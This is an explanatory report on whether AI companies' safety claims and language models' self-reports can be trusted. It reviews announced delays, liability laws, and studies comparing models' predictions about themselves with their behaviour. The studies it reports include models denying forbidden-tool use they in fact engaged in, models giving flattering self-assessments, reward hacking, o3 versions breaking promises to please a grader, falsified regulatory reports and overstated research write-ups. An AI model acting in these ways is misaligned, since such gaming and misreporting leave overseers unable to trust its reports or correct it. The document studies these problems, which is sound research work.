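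Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. He proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran waiting periods through the same model. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Estimated postponement | What it postpones |
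|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The waiting period has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again to each model. Gould and Bostock still find the effect limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout, but Amodei called it an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario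 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little was offered.

Spence's condition shows why the size of the cost matters. In the invented example of a delayed launch, a six-week delay costs a careless company 14, so it wouldn't copy the delay to win approval worth 10. If the announced six weeks set the company back by only three days, the delay would cost it about 1, and it would copy it. The announcement therefore helps an evaluator distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if the delay would cost a careless company more than the approval is worth.

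However, the two-to-three-day figure probably understates the loss to Anthropic. It measures how much later dangerous AI arrives, which is what the public cares about. Anthropic also cares about when it can sell its next model, and it could lose customers over a six-week gap there even if its research hardly slowed. The company's loss is therefore somewhere between a few days and six weeks of its lead, and the evidence doesn't show where in that range it falls.

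Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on news of the delay. Given the number of shares implied by the $83 offer price and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's market value. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's had dipped below the offer price only a week before. But if the announcement caused even a small part of the rise, investors expected it to bring in more than it cost. The delay is therefore not an obvious sacrifice, though it may still be sincere, since a careful company also comes out ahead in Spence's theory.

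Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The six-week delay is at most a small exception, and by Lifland's estimate it would hardly meet the standard Mowshowitz set for admitting an error.

### The November 2026 statement

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, and one day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

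The signatories gave up little by signing, and some have interests of their own. They include a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation. The range of signatories is more informative than their number. People who want AI development to stop signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known for wanting it to go faster, and the two sides are unlikely to share a motive for exaggerating.

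Some of the statement's charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" doesn't fit the largest change, which Anthropic announced in a long post explaining what it was dropping.

The charge that Anthropic is racing is true, but racing is weak evidence of carelessness if the company believes what it says, that powerful AI is coming anyway and it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if somebody else does, which would make stopping alone a bad bet. Racing therefore does little to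 distinguish a careful company that believes this from a careless one that wants the money.

Evidence that a company means what it says has to come from choices that a company seeking only approval would make differently. Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when that meant giving something up, sometimes has not, and at other times had no choice. A list of all the occasions when Anthropic faced such a choice, including those when it chose the revenue, would be much stronger evidence than the claim.

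### Laws against false statements

In Kartik's model of lying costs, reports become more informative as the penalty for a false one rises. Several laws now impose such penalties on AI companies, but each law covers different statements.

| Law | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and about following the company's own framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
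| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements and missing reports | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Information that the European Commission requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Securities Act, section 11 | The documents with which a company registers its shares for sale | People who bought the shares | Their losses, measured from the offer price |

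SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their published frameworks. The law excuses statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but wrongly says its safeguards are adequate could therefore still be liable if it had no reasonable basis for thinking so. This gives companies a reason to look for problems as well as to report them.

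In the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the rule against false or materially misleading statements in or about the required documents applied only to developers who made them knowingly. The state then rewrote the law to follow California's more closely.

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in answer to a request. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a company can be fined for a selective answer. But the rule applies only to what a company tells the Commission, so a misleading blog post could be punished only under some other law.

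American securities law carries by far the largest possible penalty. When Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, it had to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus given to investors. Under section 11, buyers can sue if that statement misstated an important fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability for most of the document by showing that they investigated it reasonably, which gives people outside the safety team a financial reason to check the team's claims.

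If a false statement made the shares worthless, Anthropic could owe up to the whole $81 billion it raised, about 80,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. But liability under securities law depends on investors losing money. A buyer who paid $83 a share and still held shares worth $98.85 each would have no loss to recover, even if the prospectus had falsely described the company's safety work. A risk that falls mainly on the public also may not count as important to shareholders.

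Selling shares to the public also changed how much weight Anthropic's statements elsewhere deserve. A general ban on securities fraud covers a listed company's statements to the market, though here an investor must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Amodei's announcement about the six-week delay came eleven days after the shares began trading, so investors who bought on the news might have a case if the delay were invented. The basic facts, such as the dates, therefore deserve a smaller discount than they would have before the sale. The law gives much less reason to trust the description of the delay as "very substantial", which is a matter of opinion.

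### Candour or caution

A company that faces a penalty for false statements can respond by telling the truth or, often more easily, by making fewer claims that anyone could prove false. For example, "Our staff can stop any model within a minute" could be proved false, but "we take containment extremely seriously" hardly could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes the specific claim that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An evaluator can give that claim more credit than the general assurances around it, because OpenAI would struggle to explain it away if it were wrong.

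Anthropic's documents show some signs of caution. The company now uses a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known scaling policy, to meet its legal obligations. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Karnofsky's stated reasons for flexible goals have nothing to do with lawsuits, and they may well be the real ones. But under this arrangement, the most ambitious promises are the least likely to be enforceable, because missing a roadmap goal would not obviously mean that Anthropic had made a false statement.

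Liability also changes how informative a warning is. A company that describes the dangers of its own product is usually making an admission against interest, but in a prospectus the warning protects the company, since buyers can hardly complain about a risk it told them of. Careful and careless companies both list everything that might go wrong, because their lawyers give them the same advice. An evaluator should therefore learn little from a general warning in a prospectus that AI could be catastrophic. A plain reassurance in the same document is more informative than usual, because a lawyer approved it despite the risk of liability.

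AI safety laws limit this retreat by requiring companies to publish information. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model at release. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Companies can't legally stay completely silent, but they can still be vague. The climate targets are a discouraging precedent, since companies in countries with disclosure rules were more likely to let a target disappear. OpenAI's disputed table of safeguards suggests that a company can also defend itself by arguing about what its framework means.

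Stronger penalties alone would probably make companies' frameworks vaguer, because a company faces the least legal risk when its framework commits it to nothing definite. Regulators could instead specify what companies must report, such as the results of a named test or the number of times a model left its test environment, and penalise false answers to those questions. A company can't make a number vague, although it may still have some freedom in how it counts.

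Ordinary liability for harm doesn't depend on anyone believing a company's statements. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that AI regulation should not weaken this liability, and that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei gives up little by saying so. But if lawmakers agreed, careless companies can expect to pay more than careful ones because they would probably cause more harm.

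## What language models say about themselves compared with what they do

A developer can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations where people will use it, and tests that involve long tasks and many tools are slow and expensive. Asking the model what it would do takes seconds. Researchers have tried to make such answers more honest by rewarding accuracy, but it helps to know first how well the answers predict the model's behavior when accuracy isn't rewarded.

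Blandfort and Pawar tested this unusually thoroughly by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and comparing the predictions with what the models did. Seven evaluations covered exam knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), reward hacking (choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and blackmail and similar sabotage. The other two used a simulated airline help desk, where the model could break company policy or hand the customer to a human. They tested six small or mid-sized models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning mode both on and off, for twelve entries in total.

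Blandfort and Pawar used one part of the data to choose the wording of their questions. They wrote down thirteen predictions about the rest before scoring it once. Nine predictions held, one held partly and three failed.

### The sycophancy test, step by step

The sycophancy test uses 20 multiple-choice exam questions from each of 57 subjects. The model answers a question, and then the user insists that a different option is right. For each subject, the researchers record how often the model gives up a correct answer. If a model answered 16 law questions correctly and then gave up four of those answers, its rate for law would be 25%.

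Blandfort and Pawar then describe the exchange to the model, name the subject and ask it to predict in how many of 100 such situations it would switch to the user's option. They also ask how often a capable AI assistant would switch. In their example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% to both questions.

Finally, they compare the predictions with the measured rates in 23 subjects they kept aside. Their main score is the correlation, which measures how well the predictions track differences between subjects in how often the model gives in. Suppose a model's true rates in three subjects are 10%, 30% and 50%, and it predicts 0%, 20% and 40%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is 10 points too low. They measure that kind of error separately. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

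Llama predicted 0% for every subject, so its self-report had no predictive value. When it was given the exact questions and predicted the outcome of each one, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the actual outcomes. The average of the other models' measured rates, which used no self-report from Llama, had a correlation of 0.37.

### Predictions about "you" and about AI in general

Across all the models and evaluations, the average correlations were:

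| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured behaviour in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model's answer, given that same record | +0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
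| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to explaining about 6% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.53 to explaining about 28%.

Showing the model the exact questions clearly improved its predictions of its own behaviour. To test whether the improvement came from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar used a *generic-agent control*, in which they showed the model the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. These answers predicted the model's own behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. Given the margin of error, asking about "you" could be better by about 0.03 at most.

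The models' answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). When a model read a record of past behaviour and predicted the rest, it did no better with its own record than with another model's. So the useful information came from the questions and the records, which any reader could use.

The figure of 0.53 is weaker evidence against models' self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from comparing a model's guess about itself with other models' measured results on the same tests. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat this comparison as a standard that self-knowledge has to meet. It does suggest that a developer who has already tested several similar models should look at those results before asking a new model about itself.

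These results would be trivial if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing about an individual model to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If $r$ were 0.6 and $c$ were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. The estimates ran from about 4% for exam knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The failure on exam knowledge is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, but in the other areas there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

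After allowing for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a small correlation of 0.12, mostly in the tests of sycophancy and demographic bias. This could be limited self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions in a way that the other models' average misses.

### Denial and flattery

In the forbidden-tools evaluation, a model works on a task under growing pressure and can finish it with either a safe tool or a prohibited one that works equally well. All twelve entries predicted that they would essentially never use the prohibited tool. In the scenarios kept for the final test, three never did, and the other nine used it about 42% of the time on average.

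Every entry said "I would never do that" whether or not it was true, so the answer had a likelihood ratio of one. The three well-behaved entries were right about themselves, but the correlations don't reflect this because a model that never misbehaves has no pattern of misbehavior to predict.

The answers were also too favourable. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. For exam scores, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher, and for demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering, the difference was close to zero. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce this pattern of flattering errors. But Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the final results, so it should be repeated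 on new data.

An evaluator can't correct for this by adding 15 points to every answer, because the shift was about 6 points for the forbidden tools and 32 for reward hacking. Answers about AI in general were also too low, by an average of 7 points across all the evaluations.

Part of the shift may come from the two questions prompting different kinds of answers. A model asked about itself often states a rule, such as "I would not", and gives exactly 0%, whereas the same model estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In one sycophancy example, the model reasoned that a typical assistant would give a lot of weight to the user's confidence, and it predicted 100%. In 27% of paired answers to the same item, the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for AI in general, while only 3% of pairs showed the reverse.

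It is harder to tell whether any of the models knew how they behaved and hid it. Spelling out the behaviour made the denials stronger. A Gemini model's prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero once the description made clear that it meant picking a wrong answer for points. Llama 4 Maverick gave graded answers about forbidden tools when the question used slang and included a remark that models do this all the time. Those answers had a correlation of about 0.47 with its behaviour, which suggests that the formal question had suppressed something the model knew. But the same wording didn't work on the other models, and promises of anonymity changed nothing.

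Models' ignorance of their own behaviour probably explains most of the weak correlations, and a trained habit of describing themselves favourably probably explains the low numbers. Deliberate concealment is possible, but the results can be explained without it.

### Larger models and the limits of the study

The frontier models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. Across all twelve entries, the more capable ones tended to describe themselves somewhat better, but chance could easily explain the trend. Frontier models clearly improved only at predicting AI assistants in general.

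Blandfort and Pawar list several limits. They used nine public evaluations and at most a low level of reasoning. Each correlation for a single model is based on 7 to 33 situations, so only the averages are trustworthy. In the long agentic tests, the model saw only the opening situation and had to forecast everything that followed, which is hard even for a forecaster who knows the model well. The safest frontier models often misbehaved too rarely to be scored. They may also have recognised the tests, which could make their measured behaviour misleading.

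### Questionnaires about personality and habits

Other researchers have asked whether models that describe themselves as, for example, more cautious than other models really are. An early difficulty was that most questionnaires came from human psychology. Han and colleagues found in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) that models answered personality questionnaires coherently, but the resulting profiles didn't predict their choices in behavioural tasks. The models may have described themselves badly, or traits such as extraversion may not describe chatbots well.

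In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) ruled out the second explanation by writing 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits.

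The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, which was within the margin of error of zero. Unreliable raters can't explain this, because the ratings were consistent enough for accurate self-descriptions to have reached between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Wordiness came closest, at 0.40. For caution, which the raters judged most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

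If every model overrated itself by the same amount, neither the models' ranking nor the correlation between self-reports and behavior would change. Uneven overrating could weaken the correlation somewhat, but a simpler explanation is that the models lack accurate information about their own behavior. Their answers were very stable from one run to the next, so consistency is not a sign of accuracy.

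Contreras also had other language models rate the replies. Models' self-descriptions of how helpful and engaged they were had a correlation of 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. This is one of several statistical tests, on 25 models, and the result could be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who checks a model's self-description by asking another model could get a false confirmation, perhaps because both models have learned the same idea of a good assistant.

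In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers and others (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-ratings with the advice the models give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who considered it would have waited, but Grok 4 advised booking.

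All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for recommending impulsive behaviour. Yet in dilemmas where people were fairly evenly divided, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is a little weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows what percentage a rating of three out of seven should correspond to, and the instructions forced the models to pick a side. The stronger evidence is that the models' ratings often failed to predict which of them would give the more impulsive advice, which scale differences can't explain. Bias probably contributed as well as ignorance, since every model chose the flattering half of the scale.

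### When stated intentions predict behaviour

Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions predict them better. For example, knowing that someone intends to go to the gym on Tuesday is more useful for predicting whether they will go than knowing that they call themselves conscientious. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions. They varied each model's sampling settings and instructions, then checked whether the versions that stated a stronger intention also acted on it more.

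| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, questionnaire answers correlated with behavior at an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the 0.47 typical of people. Personality questions predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. These results are the best evidence that a model's words can match its later actions, and they show that some earlier failures came from asking about overly general traits.

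The match between what models said and what they did depended mostly on the model seeing its earlier answers. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation overall. The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their sycophantic behaviour changed completely. The questionnaire seems to have worked as a weak instruction, so models resisted pressure after being asked whether they would. A developer who asks such questions just before a test may therefore get both a reassuring answer and unusually good behaviour.

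Honesty is the main exception, since most of that correlation survived. But the task tested how models state and revise their confidence in an answer, which is fairly different from lying to cover up misconduct. Versions that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Neither general ignorance nor flattery explains such a stable reversal. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the stated intention and the biased responses come from the same training.

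How closely a model's stated values match its decisions can depend heavily on the test method. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then gave them dilemmas in which those values conflicted. When the models had to choose a side every time, Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its decisions. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because this left only its firmer preferences in the comparison.

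Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas removed the match for many models, often because they hardly ever chose a side. So some of the apparent gap between what models say and what they do arises because researchers force an answer where a model has no settled preference. The higher figure measures only how well a model's firm opinions predict its decisions when it has to decide. A developer who wanted to show that a model lives up to its stated values could try several methods and publish the most favourable result, so an evaluator should give more credit to a result if the developer committed to the method in advance.

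### Preferences that shape advice but not effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement. The researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They showed five frontier models pairs drawn from 72 entities and asked which one they preferred. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The models' preferences and donation advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give advice more often when they liked the entities less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

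The donation result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two questions are very similar, since a model that prefers one charity and then recommends it is giving the same opinion twice. The refusals are better evidence that preferences affect conduct, because nobody asked the models to refuse selectively.

The link weakened when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers detected no effect on complex tasks with tools.

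*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) followed this up with essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. Seven models first chose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Their choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the others. The models then entered a writing competition in which winning would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing whether the writer had ranked the outcome high or low.

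The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. A plain instruction to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time, so the writing tasks could reveal differences in effort. Entries written for a harmful cause won about 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the models responded to some consequences.

This gap could arise without ignorance or dishonesty, because the models may have reported their rankings correctly even if those rankings don't motivate them in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that preferences measured by direct questions don't carry over to strategic games. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task varied with who would receive a donation at the end, so the question isn't settled.

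### Predicting one answer and knowing a habit

Several studies have found that models have some self-knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2025) trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second word. A model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. Betley, Bao and colleagues (*Tell Me About Yourself*, 2025) trained models to make risky choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported that a model could recognise its own writing at a rate better than chance, although a later test of ten models found that they could rarely recognise theirs.

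Predicting a single reply is a different skill from knowing a habit. Someone asked how they would answer "What is the capital of France?" can answer the question and report the result. To say how often they give in to pressure, they need to remember many occasions or have a summary of them. Similarly, a language model may be able to work out its reply to one prompt while reading that prompt, but no single conversation shows how often it gives in across hundreds of them.

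Blandfort and Pawar tested this by training models as Binder did. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of single replies rose from 46% to 74%, while the correlation between its self-reports and its habits went from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. A developer therefore can't use good predictions of single replies as evidence that a model knows how it tends to behave.

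They also trained four models directly on records of how readily each had agreed with various kinds of statement. This worked better. On new categories of statement, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. But predictions of other kinds of behaviour showed little consistent improvement, and the training changed the habits that the models were learning to describe. Llama's tendency to agree moved by an average of 27 percentage points and Gemma's by 5, so Llama partly learned to describe how it had behaved before the training. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again after training to know whether the new description was right.

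Betley and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Blandfort and Pawar's because it concerns a habit rather than a single reply. The two results may differ because training had just made Betley and colleagues' models take risks consistently, whereas most habits vary between situations and nobody designed them. A model might then be able to report that it tends to take risks, but not when it is most likely to take them.

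Researchers have also tested whether models can notice what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added a pattern associated with a particular concept to their internal activity. The models sometimes reported an injection and named the concept, and more capable models did better.

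Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were detecting something odd without identifying it as internal. They added trials that altered the model's input text and left its internal activity alone. Three openly available models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, because outsiders have no access to their internals, so the Claude result might still hold up under it.

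They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. A simple program that saw only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so success didn't require the models to examine their own internal activity. Even a model that could detect an injected thought would have shown only that it can report one passing state, and it might still not know how often it lies.

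### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Xu and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it, including on ethical questions.

Suppose a model attacks a real software project during a security test. When researchers ask it about such an attack in a separate conversation, it says the attack would be harmful.

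Ignorance of the harm would then be a poor explanation for the attack. But the question called for a moral judgement, and a model can judge an act correctly without predicting that it won't commit the act. The gap between judgement and action would be closer to the one Zhou and Ackerman found, where an opinion expressed in one setting had no influence in another. The model could also have been acting strategically, giving the approved answer while pursuing the task regardless, but its words and actions would be the same either way.

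Under each explanation, an evaluator can take a model's statement that an act is wrong as evidence that the model can recognise the problem, but only as weak evidence that it won't commit the act.

### Reports on finished work

Models also report on work they have already done, which should be easier than forecasting because they can read the results. Suppose a developer asks a model to run experiments to find a better training method, and the model's write-up claims a larger improvement than the experiments show.

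A lack of self-knowledge would explain little here because the model is describing experiments, not its own dispositions, but it could still have misunderstood the results. Small improvements are easy to confuse with noise, and a researcher who tries many variations and reports the best one will usually overestimate it unintentionally. If the errors in many such write-ups mostly made the work look better, that would suggest bias, perhaps from training that rewards reports for sounding successful. To show that the model was misreporting strategically, the developer would need evidence that it had recognised a result as poor and then described it as good.

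A developer who uses models for research can check a model's claim about finished work against the experiment itself, which isn't possible with a forecast. The developer can rerun the main result or have a program take the figures directly from the logs, and then has little need to rely on the model's description of its success.

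## Experiments that reward or punish the report itself

The people who judge a self-report often have some control over how it is rewarded or punished. A developer decides which answers raise a model's score in training, and a regulator decides how much to cut the fine for a company that reports its own violation. Researchers have changed such incentives, or studied regulators who did, to see whether the reports became more honest.

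### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by making the grader's wishes conflict with everyone else's. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They call acting to please the grader *reward-seeking*.

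They began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A language model wrote about 9,200 news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Then both copies wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotes:

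$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double})$$

$R$ is the share of programs that mostly use double quotes. If that share is 80% for the first copy and 30% for the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test in one case and wrote the code that users wanted. The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how AI models respond, so the model can't just imitate what it has read.

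The two parties have to disagree because the first version of the experiment described one party's preference at a time, which let a model assume that the other party agreed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might write what the grader likes because it assumes that users like it too.

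To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with. Their explanation is plausible, but the result makes changes in the gap easier to trust than its exact size.

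They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of its rivals. All four versions resolved conflicts between users, leadership and EU law in much the same way, so the later ones had probably not just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the other tasks.

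The documents for the last experiment present a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
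|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late version mostly sided with the grader against its developer.

A promise is a self-report about future conduct. The late version kept its promise only 13% of the time when it thought the grader would reward breaking it, compared with 91% in the other condition. This gives a kept promise a likelihood ratio of 7 between the two beliefs about the grader, compared with about 1.3 for the early version. Although a kept promise is weak evidence that the late version is honest, it therefore tells an evaluator a good deal about what the model thinks its grader wants.

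A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether the later versions had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so remembered them more often, and found that neither explained the results. But both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much, so they evidently changed more than the model's belief about the grader. These versions of o3 also differ from the one OpenAI released, which had safety training.

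The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way has become a reward-seeker.

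### How training spreads a trait

OpenAI presumably didn't set out to teach o3 to side with its grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait like this more common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, applied to training, it is:

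$$\text{change in how common a trait is} = \frac{\text{covariance of the trait with reward}}{\text{average reward}}$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher than answers without it. Suppose a model reassures the user in 40% of its answers, and these score 0.8 on average while the others score 0.6. If a round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its score, the share of reassuring answers rises from 40% to 47%. This could happen even if the grader does not reward reassurance itself, for example because the reassuring answers were also better written.

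*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this on small language models by constructing a trait that accompanied good answers but did not affect their scores. Every run used the same scoring rule, but what happened to the trait depended on how closely it was associated with quality and how common it was at the start. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, even if it would have scored well.

Training can't reward a model for admitting mistakes if it never admits any, so a developer has to supply some examples first. If a model does admit mistakes, punishment can quickly make it do so less often. Suppose 20% of its answers contain an admission, and the grader scores those 0.4 and the others 0.8. If a round of training reweights answers in proportion to their scores, the share with admissions falls to 11%. The model may make fewer mistakes as a result, but it could also just stop mentioning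 them. For this reason, researchers worry about training that punishes a model for what it writes in its chain of thought.

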